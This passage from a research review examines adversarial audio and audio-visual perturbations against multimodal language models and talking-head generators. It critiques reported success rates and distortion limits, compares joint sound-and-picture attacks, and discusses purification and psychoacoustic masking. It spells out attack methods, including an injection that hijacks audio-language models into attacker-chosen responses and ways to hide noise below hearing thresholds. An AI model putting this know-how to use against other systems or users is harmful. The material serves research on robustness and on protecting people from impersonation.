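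Some of the rankings are less certain than they appear in the table. The output-likelihood result comes from a run with 300,000 optimisation steps on 2,000 training clips. Two shorter runs of 200,000 steps reached 64.1% with 1,000 clips and 1.9% with 20,000. Hussain and colleagues argue that long optimisation on a small set of clips works best, but the 2,000-clip run fits this poorly. It had more steps than the run that reached 64.1%. It also made more passes over its clips than a run of 121,000 steps on 1,000 clips, which reached 36.8%.

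Two of the success rates also conflict with accuracy figures elsewhere in the study. If the picture-attention attack changed 18.7% of correct answers, accuracy could not have stayed above 82%, even if every previously wrong answer had become right, but the study gives 92%. For the attention-structure attack, the maximum is 84% and the study gives 91%. Both attacks are well behind the frontier, so correcting these figures would not change which attacks lie on it.

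### Is the distortion really low?

According to the abstract, attacks can succeed with an LPIPS of at most 0.08 and an SI-SNR above 0 dB. Only three of the seven attacks meet both limits, and the best of them succeeds 56.2% of the time. The encoder attack does not meet the SI-SNR limit, and the combined attack, which provides the headline figure of 96%, meets neither.

The limits are also loose. At 0 dB the noise has as much energy as the original sound, and according to the study's appendix, the perturbation dominates the original at negative values. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognisers, uses noise levels from 17 to 37 dB, with several of the main comparisons at 27 dB. Noise at 27 dB has about 1/500 of the original's energy, and the encoder noise in *SoundBreak* has roughly 750 times as much energy as that. The two studies use slightly different ratios, but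 these nearly agree when the noise is unrelated to the original.

An LPIPS of 0.08 is hard to interpret for sound. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) gives reference points for photographs. Re-encoding an image as a nearly lossless JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, cropping it by two pixels and resizing it gave 0.074, and adversarial noise gave 0.067. The adversarial noise was visible on close inspection in a minority of the images, so even in photographs, a value in this range does not guarantee that the noise is invisible.

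On spectrograms, the measure seems to respond weakly to loud noise, since noise with about as much energy as the original scored only 0.06. This is possibly because these spectrograms use a logarithmic scale. Where the noise and the original are equally strong, adding them raises the level by only about 3 dB, a small change in the image. Hussain and colleagues did not ask listeners, so nobody knows how often people would notice any of the seven perturbations.

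The starting point of the optimisation may explain much of the loudness. Hussain and colleagues start from a recording of ringing bells, clipped to the budget, because they found this made the result sound more natural on its own. Four of the seven perturbations have an SI-SNR between −1.0 and 0.6 dB despite very different objectives, most likely because they all started from the bells. If so, these figures mainly reflect how loud the bells were, and quieter noise might have worked as well. Measuring the distortion and success rate of the bells alone would help to settle this.

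### What a larger budget buys

Hussain and colleagues list budgets of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for waveforms that range from −1 to 1. A budget of 1.0 therefore allows noise as loud as the loudest sound the file can hold, and 0.3 allows peaks at 30% of the maximum amplitude. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025), a study of images, treats a budget of 1.0 as unconstrained and 0.01 as imperceptible.

The budget is also a poor guide to how loud the noise is. For a clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, as in the earlier worked example, steady noise at the full 0.3 would give an SNR of about −16 dB. The encoder noise had an SNR of −1.8 dB, so on clips of that loudness it would be far below even the smallest limit for most of its length. Raising the limit therefore may not make the noise much louder.

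For the encoder attack, Hussain and colleagues quote these results, with training continued until it stopped helping:

| Budget | Success rate | Training passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49.2% | 213 |
| 0.7 | 51.9% | 265 |
| 1.0 | 73.5% | 209 |

They call the budget's effect non-monotonic, meaning that success does not always rise with the budget. But these three rates do rise, so any dip must involve the budget of 0.5, whose success rate appears only as a point on a graph. The three rates better support the narrower claim that raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.7 barely helped. If this test also used 2,000 questions, chance alone could produce a difference of 2.7 points.

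The main encoder attack reached 89.1% on the same model, higher than any of these three results, with at most 150 training passes. If it used a budget of 0.5, the curve peaks sharply there. If not, two attacks with the same objective and budget differed by at least 15 points, and variation between runs could explain most of the curve's shape. Hussain and colleagues do not report the distortion at each budget, so their data do not show how success varies with stealth.

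Attacks on images give clearer trade-off curves. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 100 image pairs. The right-hand column gives the lowest PSNR possible under each perturbation budget.

| Budget | Average success rate | Minimum PSNR |
|---|---|---|
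| 4/255 | 4.0% | 36 dB |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | 30 dB |
| 16/255 | 60.0% | 24 dB |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | 18 dB |

Success rises with each increase in budget, but the largest budget is far above what researchers usually consider imperceptible. More optimisation steps can partly make up for a smaller budget. The attack succeeded 29.0% of the time with 50 steps at 16/255 and about as often with 300 steps at 8/255, so six times as many steps halved the budget needed for that success rate. Extra steps help only up to a point, since going from 300 to 500 steps at 16/255 added only 2.3 percentage points.

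In other image studies, effectiveness levels off early as the noise budget grows. *LAMP* (2026) tests shared perturbations on models that process several images at once, and finds little improvement above 12/255. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports the same threshold for an attack that makes a model give images better scores than they deserve. Two rival attacks in that study became less effective as the budget grew, probably because stronger noise leaves visible flaws, which the model penalises. Effectiveness can therefore fall even when the optimiser works correctly.

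The effect of the budget also depends on the model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B succeeded more than 45% of the time at larger budgets. The success rate of the same kind of attack on Phi-3.5-Vision stayed near 2% at every budget tested, so making the perturbation less stealthy barely helped the attacker.

### Other models and other recordings

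The 96% success rate applies only to VideoLLaMA2. For the two Qwen models, Hussain and colleagues report success rates only for the output-likelihood attack, which was the weakest of the seven attacks on VideoLLaMA2. Even with full access to the model, it changed just 5.1% of correct answers on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 4.4% on Qwen 3 Omni. Perturbations computed on one model and tested on another changed between 1.1% and 4.6% of correct answers. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the attacks exploit features of a particular model. That may be true, but this attack is a poor test of transfer because it barely works even on the model it was made for.

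The encoder attack's effect was measured by how similar the altered features were to the originals, where 1 means their direction did not change. Noise computed on each model's own encoder lowered the similarity to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2, 0.74 on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 0.93 on Qwen 3 Omni. The encoder of Qwen 3 Omni, the newest model, was therefore hard to disturb even for an attacker who could see its parameters. Encoder design may account for part of the difference, since the two Qwen models use Whisper-style encoders and VideoLLaMA2 does not.

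Transfer between collections of recordings was also weak. Encoder noise computed on musical performances succeeded on 89.1% of questions about other musical clips but on only 2.3% of AVQA questions. The gap between speech collections may be smaller. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a targeted attack that needs only the audio encoder and uses one shared perturbation for each target phrase. When tested on other speech collections, perturbations computed on audiobooks succeeded 72.8% to 92.6% of the time, depending on the phrase, while random noise never produced a target phrase.

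Noise in the picture has transferred between models more successfully. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025), noise computed on BLIP-2, a model of still images and text, succeeded about 58% of the time against video models on two sets of questions. But transfer can require visible noise. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, small perturbations had no effect on commercial models, which still described the altered images accurately.

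Hussain and colleagues also added their perturbations to audiobook recordings and transcribed them with Whisper, which they had not used to compute the noise. The output-likelihood noise succeeded 98.2% of the time, the encoder noise 97.4%, the combined noise 66.9% and the other four types between 7% and 18%. They conclude that speech recognisers respond mainly to the magnitude of the noise.

Magnitude cannot fully explain why some noise succeeds. The encoder noise is 4.5 dB quieter than the combined noise, yet it raised the word error rate by 96 percentage points, compared with 49 for the combined noise. It is also less than 1 dB louder than the picture-attention noise, which succeeded only 18.0% of the time. The encoder noise succeeded more than 97% of the time with an LPIPS of 0.08, which is within the abstract's limit for low distortion, although the abstract describes the success rates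 above 97% as occurring under severe distortion.

The output-likelihood noise that made Whisper fail changed fewer than 5% of the Qwen models' answers, although their encoders resemble Whisper's. Whisper has to get every word right to produce a correct transcript, but a model may be able to answer a question about a clip from a rough idea of the sound, or from the picture alone. An attacker may therefore need louder noise to mislead an audio-video model than to spoil a transcript.

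### Much quieter noise against audio-language models

Attacks on audio-only models have succeeded with far quieter noise. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) computed a separate perturbation for each recording to make speech models keep generating output until they reached a set limit. With a budget of 0.0001, the attack succeeded on 87% of recordings with one model and 84% with another, while random noise never succeeded.

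That budget is 3,000 times smaller than the smallest one in *SoundBreak*, if both studies use the same scale. In a standard 16-bit file, each sample could change by at most about three of the 65,536 levels. For a clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, the SNR would be at least 54 dB. Such small changes might not survive compression.

The two results are not directly comparable. Cheng and colleagues fit the noise to each recording, while Hussain and colleagues use the same noise for every clip. The attacks also have different goals, and the speech models have no visual input to compensate for the noise. Still, the results show that attacks on models that process sound don't always need loud noise. It remains unknown how much quieter *SoundBreak*'s noise could be if the attacker fitted it to each clip.

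Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a less restrictive setting between these two in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. They computed noise for a chosen recording, and the noise had to work whatever the user asked about that recording. Their attack, AudioHijack, made 13 audio-language models produce responses chosen by the attacker. Average success rates on user requests not used to compute the noise ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

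The AudioHijack study also compared the distortion from different ways of limiting the noise. A fixed limit on each sample gave an average SNR of 10 to 15 dB, depending on whether the recording contained speech, music or other sounds. Penalising the total energy of the noise instead gave 22 to 27 dB. AudioHijack shapes the noise like a room echo and reached 29 to 30 dB, but that figure uses an echoing version of the recording as the reference, so it leaves out the change from the echo. The comparison gives no success rate for each method, so it does not show how effectiveness trades off against stealth. The study involved no human subjects.

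AudioHijack also shows that attacks succeed more often when the noise lasts longer. When the attacker altered 15 seconds of a recording, the success rate fell from 97% for one-minute recordings to 58% for ten-minute ones. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recordings raised it to 89%. The noise does not have to be louder, but a listener has twice as long to notice it.

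## Does changing both sound and picture give a better balance than changing one?

The sound attacks described so far get stronger when the noise is louder or lasts longer, but both make the noise easier to notice. Someone who can edit the whole video file could instead make a smaller change to the sound and add a small change to the picture. Whether this improves the balance depends on how the two changes combine inside the model and how noticeable they are together to a viewer.

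### What a fair comparison requires

Changing both streams gives a better balance if a small change in each succeeds more often than one larger change in a single stream when people are equally likely to notice either. Most studies don't test this, because they set one limit for the sound and one for the picture and let the joint attack use both in full. Every sound-only perturbation also fits within the joint attack's limits, so the best joint attack can never do worse than the best sound-only attack, but it gives viewers two changes to notice instead of one.

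Chen and Ghadiyaram's test of speech with matching on-screen text has this problem too, since it added a full-strength caption to a full-strength voice. A joint attack should also do better than the stronger of the two single-stream attacks, and which stream is stronger varies. Chen and Ghadiyaram report that on WorldSense, on-screen text led Gemini 3.7 Flash to the attacker's answer in 56.7% of cases, and speech did so in 43.4%. For talking-head generators, changing the speech often works better than changing the portrait. Jain and colleagues conclude that evaluation protocols remain fragmented outside image-text models, which may help explain why no standard comparison exists.

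A simple calculation shows when splitting the change would help. Let a change of size 1 in either stream be one that 10% of viewers notice. Suppose that the share of viewers who notice grows with the square of the size, and that noticing one change has no effect on noticing the other. A sound change of size s and a picture change of size p are then about as noticeable as a single change of size 1 if

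s² + p² = 1

Suppose also that a change of size 1 shifts the model's score by A if made to the sound and by V if made to the picture, and that the shifts add up. The best mix of the same size shifts the score by √(A² + V²), while the best change to only one of them shifts it by the larger of A and V.

| Weaker stream's effect, relative to the stronger | Gain from the best mix |
|---|---|
| 100% | 41% |
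| 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 2% |

Splitting the change between sound and picture helps most if the model depends about equally on both. The gain also depends on how the share of viewers who notice the change grows with its size. If that share grows in direct proportion to the size, the attacker does best to put the whole change in the stronger stream. If nobody notices a change below some threshold, the attacker can go up to the threshold in both streams and increase the effect by as much as 100% over changing one stream.

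Each change may also affect how noticeable the other is. Raveh and Lavie found that a demanding visual task makes people miss sounds, so a busy picture could hide noise in the soundtrack. But a strange flicker might make a viewer suspicious of the sound as well. Testing each stream separately therefore cannot show how noticeable the two changes are together.

### Event recognition and speaker detection

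Tian and Xu made an early comparison in 2021. Their classifiers identify an instrument or event from six seconds of sound and a single frame from the middle. The table shows accuracy under the one-step attack with a limit of 0.06 in each attacked stream. The last column shows what accuracy would be under the joint attack if the two single-stream attacks succeeded independently.

| Collection | No attack | Sound only | Picture only | Both | Both, if independent |
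|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC (instruments) | 88.5% | 51.9% | 45.2% | 15.4% | 26.5% |
| Kinetics-Sounds (human activities) | 72.4% | 36.4% | 26.4% | 8.1% | 13.2% |
| AVE (everyday events) | 70.4% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 8.7% | 14.3% |

On all three collections, the joint attack does more damage than it would if the effects of the two single attacks were independent. This is probably because the classifier can sometimes use an unaltered stream to correct for the altered one, which the joint attack prevents. The exact figures are uncertain, because another of Tian and Xu's tables gives 25.0% for the one-step picture attack on MIT-MUSIC, without stating a limit.

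Attacking one stream can make a model less accurate than it would be without that stream. On the MIT-MUSIC clips, a classifier that used only the picture was right 81.7% of the time. The classifier that used both streams fell to 51.9% when only the sound was attacked, even though it received the same clean picture.

The effect of a joint attack also depends on how the classifier combines the streams. On MIT-MUSIC, the joint attack left an accuracy of 15.4% when the classifier kept the sound and picture features side by side, but only 3.9% when it added them together. The test set has 104 videos, so these figures correspond to 16 and 4 correct answers. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the streams during fusion may make a model more vulnerable to joint attacks.

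None of this shows that a joint attack is stealthier. Tian and Xu saw no perceptible change when they looked at altered frames, but they did not test viewers or listeners. The one-step attack changes almost every audio sample by the full limit. If samples are scaled from −1 to 1, as is usual, a clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.05 would have a signal-to-noise ratio of about −1.6 dB, so the noise would carry more energy than the original sound. When Tian and Xu varied the strength of the joint attack, they set the audio and visual limits to the same number, which does not make the two changes equally noticeable.

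Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Push-Pull*, used much smaller changes and did test people. They attacked TalkNet, a model that detects whether the person on screen is speaking, using 450 clips that it had classified correctly. They measured mean average precision, which is 100% if the model ranks every speaking clip above every non-speaking one. The score fell to 99% when they changed only the sound, 77% when they changed only the picture and 65.2% when they changed both.

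The sound change lowered the model's score by one point by itself but by about twelve when the picture had changed too. This would favour splitting the attack between sound and picture. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sound-only attack is weak because a clip has far fewer audio samples than pixels. The limit on the sound was also very low, at 0.0005. On a scale from −1 to 1, this guarantees a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 40 dB for a clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.05. The picture limit was 0.5, probably on the 0–255 brightness scale, because on a 0–1 scale it would let an attacker turn any frame grey. A change of less than half a brightness level would disappear when software rounds the pixels to whole numbers, so the picture attack might stop working once the video is saved.

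Five volunteers compared 12 pairs of clips, each pair made up of an original and a version with both sound and picture altered. In each trial, they saw a reference clip and chose which of the two versions was more like it. They were right 53.3% of the time, or 32 times out of 60 if each volunteer judged every pair. Chen and colleagues conclude that the altered clips are hard to distinguish from the originals. With so few answers, however, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 65%, which would mean that people could tell the difference in about 30% of trials and guessed in the rest. The volunteers did not judge clips with only the sound or only the picture altered, so the test cannot show whether changing both is easier to notice than changing one.

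### Making sound and picture disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested joint attacks on eight audio-visual classifiers where the attacker cannot see the target model. Their basic attack had an average success rate of 31.7% on unfamiliar models. Hiding random stretches of the clip while computing the gradients raised that rate by up to 3.8 percentage points when they hid only sound, up to 9.3 when they hid only video, and up to 13.8 when they hid both. The combined gain is close to the sum of the individual gains, so each stream seems to contribute something separate.

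Masking probably helps because neighbouring moments of a clip contain similar information. A perturbation that still works when some moments are missing relies less on details that only one model uses. Zhang and colleagues developed this idea into a temporal-invariance objective, which directs the noise at features that change little over a clip.

Their other objective, modality misalignment, makes the sound features and picture features point in different directions. They chose it after comparing four standard attacks and finding that the more often an attack succeeded on unknown models, the less similar the two sets of features were. A comparison of four attacks cannot establish a cause, but adding misalignment as an objective did make the attack transfer better. With both objectives, the attack had a success rate of 95.2% across the eight classifiers, including the one used to compute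 the noise.

The perturbations also transferred to a much larger model. Zhang and colleagues computed noise on several classifiers, added it to 100 clips, and asked VideoLLaMA2 to name the main object making a sound in each. The model misidentified the object in 74 clips, compared with 41 for the best earlier attack. They give no error rate for the unaltered clips, so the model may have made some of these mistakes without the noise. Hussain and colleagues' sound-only noise hardly transferred, but they tested a weak attack, so the contrast only weakly suggests that changing both streams helps an attack transfer.

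An attack can cause misalignment by changing only one stream, because the similarity between the two sets of features can fall even if only one set moves. Zhang and colleagues did not compare a misalignment attack on one stream with the joint version, or measure how noticeable the perturbations were. Their results show that a better objective can raise success without a larger perturbation limit, but they do not show how the attacker should divide the change between streams.

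### Protecting a portrait and a voice

The evidence is more detailed for talking-head generators, because researchers have measured the quality of both the altered portrait and the altered speech recording. The added noise protects the owner of the portrait or recording from impersonation.

*Silence is Golden* (Gan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Silencer, which changes only the portrait. The type of talking-head generator it targets starts each frame as random noise and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the portrait and the speech. Silencer's perturbation steers these steps towards reproducing the still portrait, so the mouth moves less. It lowered the generator's lip-sync confidence from 6.40 to 4.06 on one collection of portraits and from 5.48 to 1.80 on another. Results varied widely between faces.

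*SyncBreaker* adds noise to both the portrait and the speech. Its portrait noise works like Silencer's but acts on several stages of noise removal, from those that set the overall layout to those that add fine detail. Its speech noise weakens the connection between the speech and particular regions of the face. Zhang and colleagues compute the two perturbations separately on Hallo, an open generator whose parameters they can see, and then use them together. The table shows lip-sync confidence for two sets of 50 portrait-speech pairs.

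| What they changed | Portraits with audiobook speech | Clips of people talking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.01 | 6.96 |
| Portrait | 2.82 | 2.84 |
| Speech | 1.85 | 2.50 |
| Both | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| Both, if the effects multiply | 0.87 | 1.02 |

The last row is calculated by assuming that each noise has the same proportional effect with or without the other. On the audiobook set, the portrait noise alone leaves 47% of the original score and the speech noise alone leaves 31%, so together they would leave 14%. The measured scores are very close to the calculated ones, so the two changes do not reinforce each other as they did in the classifiers. The joint attack's lower score is unsurprising because it uses the full limit in both streams.

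Altering the audio as well as the portrait looks less useful on other measures. On the clips of people talking, altering both shifted the mouth slightly less from its position in the unprotected video (3.68) than altering only the portrait did (3.83). The overall appearance of the video depended almost entirely on the portrait noise.

### Spending more on one stream or adding another

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, come closer to a fair comparison. Their method protects only the speech, but they also report results at several noise limits and with a protected portrait added. Their main test compares methods at roughly equal speech quality instead of equal noise limits. At nearly the same PESQ score, their method lowered lip-sync confidence from 5.66 to 1.33, while an attack designed for speech recognisers lowered it to 3.26.

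The table shows the options for someone who has already protected the speech with a limit of 0.004, assuming the combined tests used the same clips and speech limit as the main test.

| Protection | Lip-sync confidence | PESQ of the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, limit 0.002 | 1.90 | 2.95 |
| Speech, limit 0.004 | 1.33 | 2.52 |
| Speech, limit 0.010 | 1.03 | 1.95 |
| Speech, limit 0.004, with *SyncBreaker*'s portrait noise | 0.90 | 2.52 |
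| Speech, limit 0.004, with Silencer's portrait noise | 0.76 | 2.52 |

Raising the speech limit from 0.004 to 0.010 allows noise 8 dB louder. Adding a protected portrait lowers the lip-sync score further without making the speech sound worse, but it makes the portrait look worse. In this comparison, changing both streams therefore gives a better balance only if people mind the change to the portrait less than the louder noise, which nobody has measured.

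Returns diminish within each stream, which is one reason to expect that splitting the perturbation between sound and picture will help. Raising the speech limit from 0.002 to 0.004 lowered the score by 0.57, but raising it further to 0.010 lowered the score by only another 0.31. Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern for portraits. Their noise lowered the score from 6.40 to 4.84 with a limit of 8/255, and doubling that limit lowered the score by only another 0.77.

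Speech noise at half its usual limit leaves 34% of the original score, and portrait noise at half its usual limit leaves 76%. If the effects multiply, the two together would leave about 25%, compared with 24% for full-strength speech noise alone. By this rough estimate, splitting the change between speech and portrait would bring no benefit here, because the speech noise is so much more effective that halving it loses as much as the portrait noise adds.

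The estimate combines results from different clips and from two methods that nobody has tested together at half strength. It could also be too pessimistic, since Gan and colleagues' portrait noise was far more effective on their other collection. But Kim and colleagues' full-strength combinations performed worse than multiplication predicts, with scores of 0.90 and 0.76 instead of 0.72 and 0.51. So the evidence from talking-head generators gives little reason to expect a large gain at equal noticeability.

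### Is the quality really high?

*SyncBreaker* concludes that its method preserves the "high perceptual quality" of the protected inputs. On the audiobook set, the protected speech has a signal-to-noise ratio of 24.86 dB and a PESQ of 1.63, and the portraits have a PSNR of 29.56 dB and an SSIM of 0.69.

The claim is weakest for the speech, where the PESQ of 1.63 is close to the bottom of the scale. The noise carries only about 0.3% of the energy of the speech, but it can still be easy to hear in the pauses between words. The clips of people talking have a better PESQ of 2.45. Zhang and colleagues' speech noise has the best signal-to-noise ratio of the audio attacks they tested, so the quality is high relative to those attacks, but it may not sound high to a listener.

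In the portraits, *SyncBreaker*'s noise is fainter than that of most earlier image attacks in the comparison, which have PSNRs between 26.8 and 28.5 dB on that test set. Silencer's first version stays slightly closer to the original, at 29.91 dB. *SyncBreaker*'s low SSIM still suggests that people may notice its noise.

Kim and colleagues also describe their protected speech as high quality, but the speech recogniser Whisper got 11.7% of the words wrong. Publishers who rely on automatic captions would notice such errors even if their listeners did not mind the noise. None of the three studies asked people to rate the protected recordings. Kim and colleagues' 100 participants judged only the generated videos, choosing the one with the most noticeable lip-sync mismatch.

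### What survives purification

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their protection survives four purification methods for portraits and four for speech. The table shows lip-sync confidence after purification, compared with 6.01 for unprotected inputs.

| Purification method | Purified stream | Only this stream protected | Other stream protected and not purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Portrait | 3.24 | 0.90 |
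| Resizing | Portrait | 5.61 | 1.52 |
| DiffPure | Portrait | 5.92 | 1.92 |
| DiffShortcut | Portrait | 5.89 | 1.60 |
| Spectral gating | Speech | 5.01 | 2.37 |
| Spectral subtraction | Speech | 5.44 | 2.56 |
| DiffWave | Speech | 4.64 | 2.13 |
| WavePurifier | Speech | 5.11 | 2.40 |

JPEG compression leaves most of the portrait's protection intact. The other three methods of purifying the portrait restore lip synchronisation almost completely. DiffPure, for instance, adds random noise to the portrait, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and the perturbation. Purifying the speech is somewhat less effective but still restores most of the synchronisation.

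The last column looks much better for the defender mainly because one stream keeps its full protection. Speech noise alone gives a score of 1.85, and combining it with a portrait purified by DiffPure gives 1.92, so the portrait noise adds no protection after purification. Zhang and colleagues describe these rows as mixed-stream evaluations and do not claim that both perturbations survive purification. They never purify both inputs together. If the remaining effects multiply, using DiffPure on the portrait and spectral subtraction on the speech would bring the score back to about 5.4, close to the unprotected 6.01.

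When both inputs are protected, the impersonator still has to purify both, which can reduce quality. Spectral subtraction, for example, lowered the speech's PESQ score from 1.63 to 1.33. An impersonator who wants a convincing video may not accept speech that sounds even worse than the protected recording.

In the second version of Silencer, Gan and colleagues tried to make portrait noise harder to remove by changing the portrait through an image generator's internal features instead of pixel by pixel. After purification with DiffPure, videos made from these portraits still differed from the unprotected videos much more than videos made with the first version did (FID of 87 against 39, where higher means a larger difference). But the PSNR of the protected portraits fell from 31.4 to 27.2 dB, so the more durable change is probably also more visible. The noise that survives mostly spoils the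 picture. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that purification alters the noise's structure enough that it can't keep the mouth completely still.

Kim and colleagues' speech noise survived ordinary processing better. Lip-sync confidence was 5.66 without protection. With the noise added, it was 1.53 after Demucs, a program that separates speech from other sounds, and 2.91 after the sampling rate was halved and restored. It rose to 4.27 after purification designed specifically for their method. The purification test was harsher than real life because the purifier had access to the clean recording.

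### When the owner makes the change

An owner does not need to keep the protection secret, and could even label a portrait as protected. Stealth then only requires that the audience not mind the change, even if they can detect it. A podcast audience might accept a faint, steady hiss that listeners can detect in a forced-choice test. But every listener hears the hiss, and the protection only matters if someone tries to misuse the recording.

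Owners also cannot control which inputs an impersonator combines. They may pair the protected speech with an older, unprotected photograph, or the protected portrait with a different voice. *SyncBreaker*'s score of 0.85 applies only if both inputs carry the noise. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues compute the two perturbations separately, so that each also works alone. An attacker who edits a finished video does not face this risk, because the model receives both altered streams together. Dividing a fixed amount of change between two streams is therefore riskier for an owner than for an attacker, since the owner might end up with only half the protection.

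The owner has to act before knowing which generator the impersonator will use. *SyncBreaker*'s results all come from the generator used to compute the noise. Kim and colleagues tried their speech noise on four others. It lowered lip-sync confidence by 75% on Hallo2, whose design is close to that of the generator they had used, but by only 26% to 32% on the three with different designs. Protecting against unfamiliar generators will probably require a stronger change, and even that cannot protect recordings already public.

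An impersonator might also avoid the protected recording by cloning the voice and generating new speech. Kim and colleagues offer an optional addition that makes the clone sound like someone else. It succeeded for 44% to 99% of samples, depending on the voice-cloning system, but it weakened the protection against lip-syncing, raising the lip-sync score from 1.33 to 1.50. Strengthening it made more clones fail but raised the score to 2.22, because the same small amount of noise had to serve both purposes.

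Even a large drop in lip-sync confidence may not be enough to stop viewers from believing a video. In Kim and colleagues' test, participants comparing four protected versions chose the one made with the researchers' method as the worst match in 78.1% of cases. Viewers can therefore see the effect, but the test did not measure how many would have believed the video if they had seen it by itself, which matters more to the person being impersonated.

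### A test at equal noticeability

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how noticeable each combination of changes is, then compare the effectiveness of attacks that are equally noticeable. They could start with four levels of change in the sound and four in the picture, including none in each, which gives 16 combinations. Every combination would need the same clips, access to the model and amount of computation. Otherwise the joint attack might be more effective only because the optimiser ran for longer.

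Participants would watch complete clips with the sound on and say whether anything seemed altered. They should not know which stream to check, because they would then be more likely to miss a change in the other. Ratings of the unaltered combination would show how often people report changes that are not there. If about 20% of people notice a change, measuring that share to within five percentage points takes around 250 independent ratings. All 16 combinations would need about 4,000, or 40 ratings from each of 100 people. A real study would need somewhat more, because one person's ratings resemble each other.

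The researchers could then draw curves that connect equally noticeable combinations of sound and picture changes. One curve might connect all the combinations that 10% of viewers notice, after correcting for false reports, with a sound-only change at one end and a picture-only change at the other. The researchers would run the attack at several points along this curve and compare the success rates. Changing both streams gives a better balance if success peaks in the middle, while a peak at one end means the attacker should change only that stream. Testing 1,500 clips at each point would usually be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points in the success rate.

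The answer could depend on how noticeable the changes are. Two faint changes, one to each stream, might both be imperceptible and do better than a single change that 10% of viewers notice. When half of viewers notice, changing only the stronger stream might do better. The answer could also depend on the model, so the test should include at least one model that relies mainly on the picture and one that relies about equally on sound and picture.

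For protective changes, participants would see the portrait and hear the speech as an audience normally would, then rate how much the alteration bothers them. The researchers would also purify both inputs before generating the video, and repeat the test with only one input protected. A mixture of sound and picture changes that gives the best result when both inputs are protected could be a poor choice if impersonators often replace one of them.

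## Can a perturbation be shaped so that people miss it?

An attacker can put most of a perturbation where people are least likely to notice it. A brass band masks a faint hiss that people would hear at once in a pause, and foliage hides noise that would stand out against a clear sky. A limit that allows the same change everywhere does not account for these differences. Most of the evidence on whether shaping perturbations this way works comes from speech recordings without video.

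### How one sound hides another

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible, which is called auditory masking. In frequency masking, the two sounds play at the same time and are close in pitch. A loud tone at 1,000 hertz can hide a soft one at 1,100 hertz, but usually not an equally soft one at 4,000. In temporal masking, the quiet sound comes shortly after the loud one or, with a much shorter gap, before it. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), a method for protecting voice recordings from speech synthesisers, uses only frequency masking, like most of the attacks described below.

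Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, turned frequency masking into a limit on noise. They divide a recording into overlapping windows of 128 milliseconds and measure the energy at each frequency. In each window they look for maskers, which are peaks that people can hear and that are stronger than anything close to them in pitch. Each masker hides sounds around it, and the effect weakens with distance in pitch. Combining all the maskers with the quietest level people can hear in silence gives a masking threshold θ(k) for each frequency k. The attack then minimises

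loss on the attacker's sentence + α × average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here p(k) is the level of the noise in decibels, and α is the weight on keeping the noise hidden. The second term is zero wherever the noise stays below the threshold, so very quiet noise at one frequency cannot make up for audible noise at another.

An invented example with four frequency bands shows why this allows more energy. All levels are in decibels.

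| Band | Original sound | Masking threshold | Flat noise | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| Lower middle | 70 | 55 | 15 | 55 |
| Upper middle | 50 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| High | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| All bands together | 70.5 | – | 21.0 | 55.5 |

Noise that is equally strong in every band has to stay below the lowest threshold, which is 15 dB. Shaped noise can follow the threshold in each band and carry about 2,800 times as much energy without becoming audible. The shaped noise has an SNR of 15 dB, compared with 49 dB for the flat noise, so ranking by SNR would wrongly make it seem far less stealthy. If the attacker spread the same energy evenly, each band would receive about 49 dB, and listeners would hear a hiss in the high band.

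In *Beyond L_p clipping*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021) point out another disadvantage of a flat limit on amplitude. Cutting off the peaks of a waveform creates new harmonics, which listeners tend to find unpleasant. Their method instead reduces the level of individual frequencies, as a music equaliser does.

### Where masking stops working

The threshold depends on the recording, so an attacker who uses one perturbation for every clip, as Hussain and colleagues do, cannot keep it under every clip's threshold. An attacker targeting a live stream has a similar problem, because the sound that would hide the noise has not happened yet.

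The calculation also only estimates what people hear. Qin and colleagues set the loudest component to 96 dB, but listeners choose their own volume, which changes how much of the faintest noise they can hear. A window of 128 milliseconds is long compared with the brief moment before a loud sound when people miss a quiet one, so noise counted as hidden by a word may be audible just before the word starts.

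Masked noise may also be easy to remove. Chen and colleagues decided against masking for AudioHijack because earlier work had found that simple filtering removes such noise. *Dompteur* (2021) found in a listening test that filtering out sounds people cannot hear also forces the attacker to use sounds they can hear.

### What strict masking costs the attacker

Staying under the masking threshold can make an attack fail. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) attacked models that remove background noise from speech, as hearing aids and phones do, trying to make the cleaned-up speech contain a different sentence. A tolerance in decibels controlled how far the adversarial noise could exceed the masking threshold, while the limit on its total energy stayed the same.

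The table shows averages over 100 pairs of recordings for one of the models. A low word error rate means the output matched the attacker's sentence. POLQA, the successor to PESQ, compares the altered input with the original, and higher scores are better.

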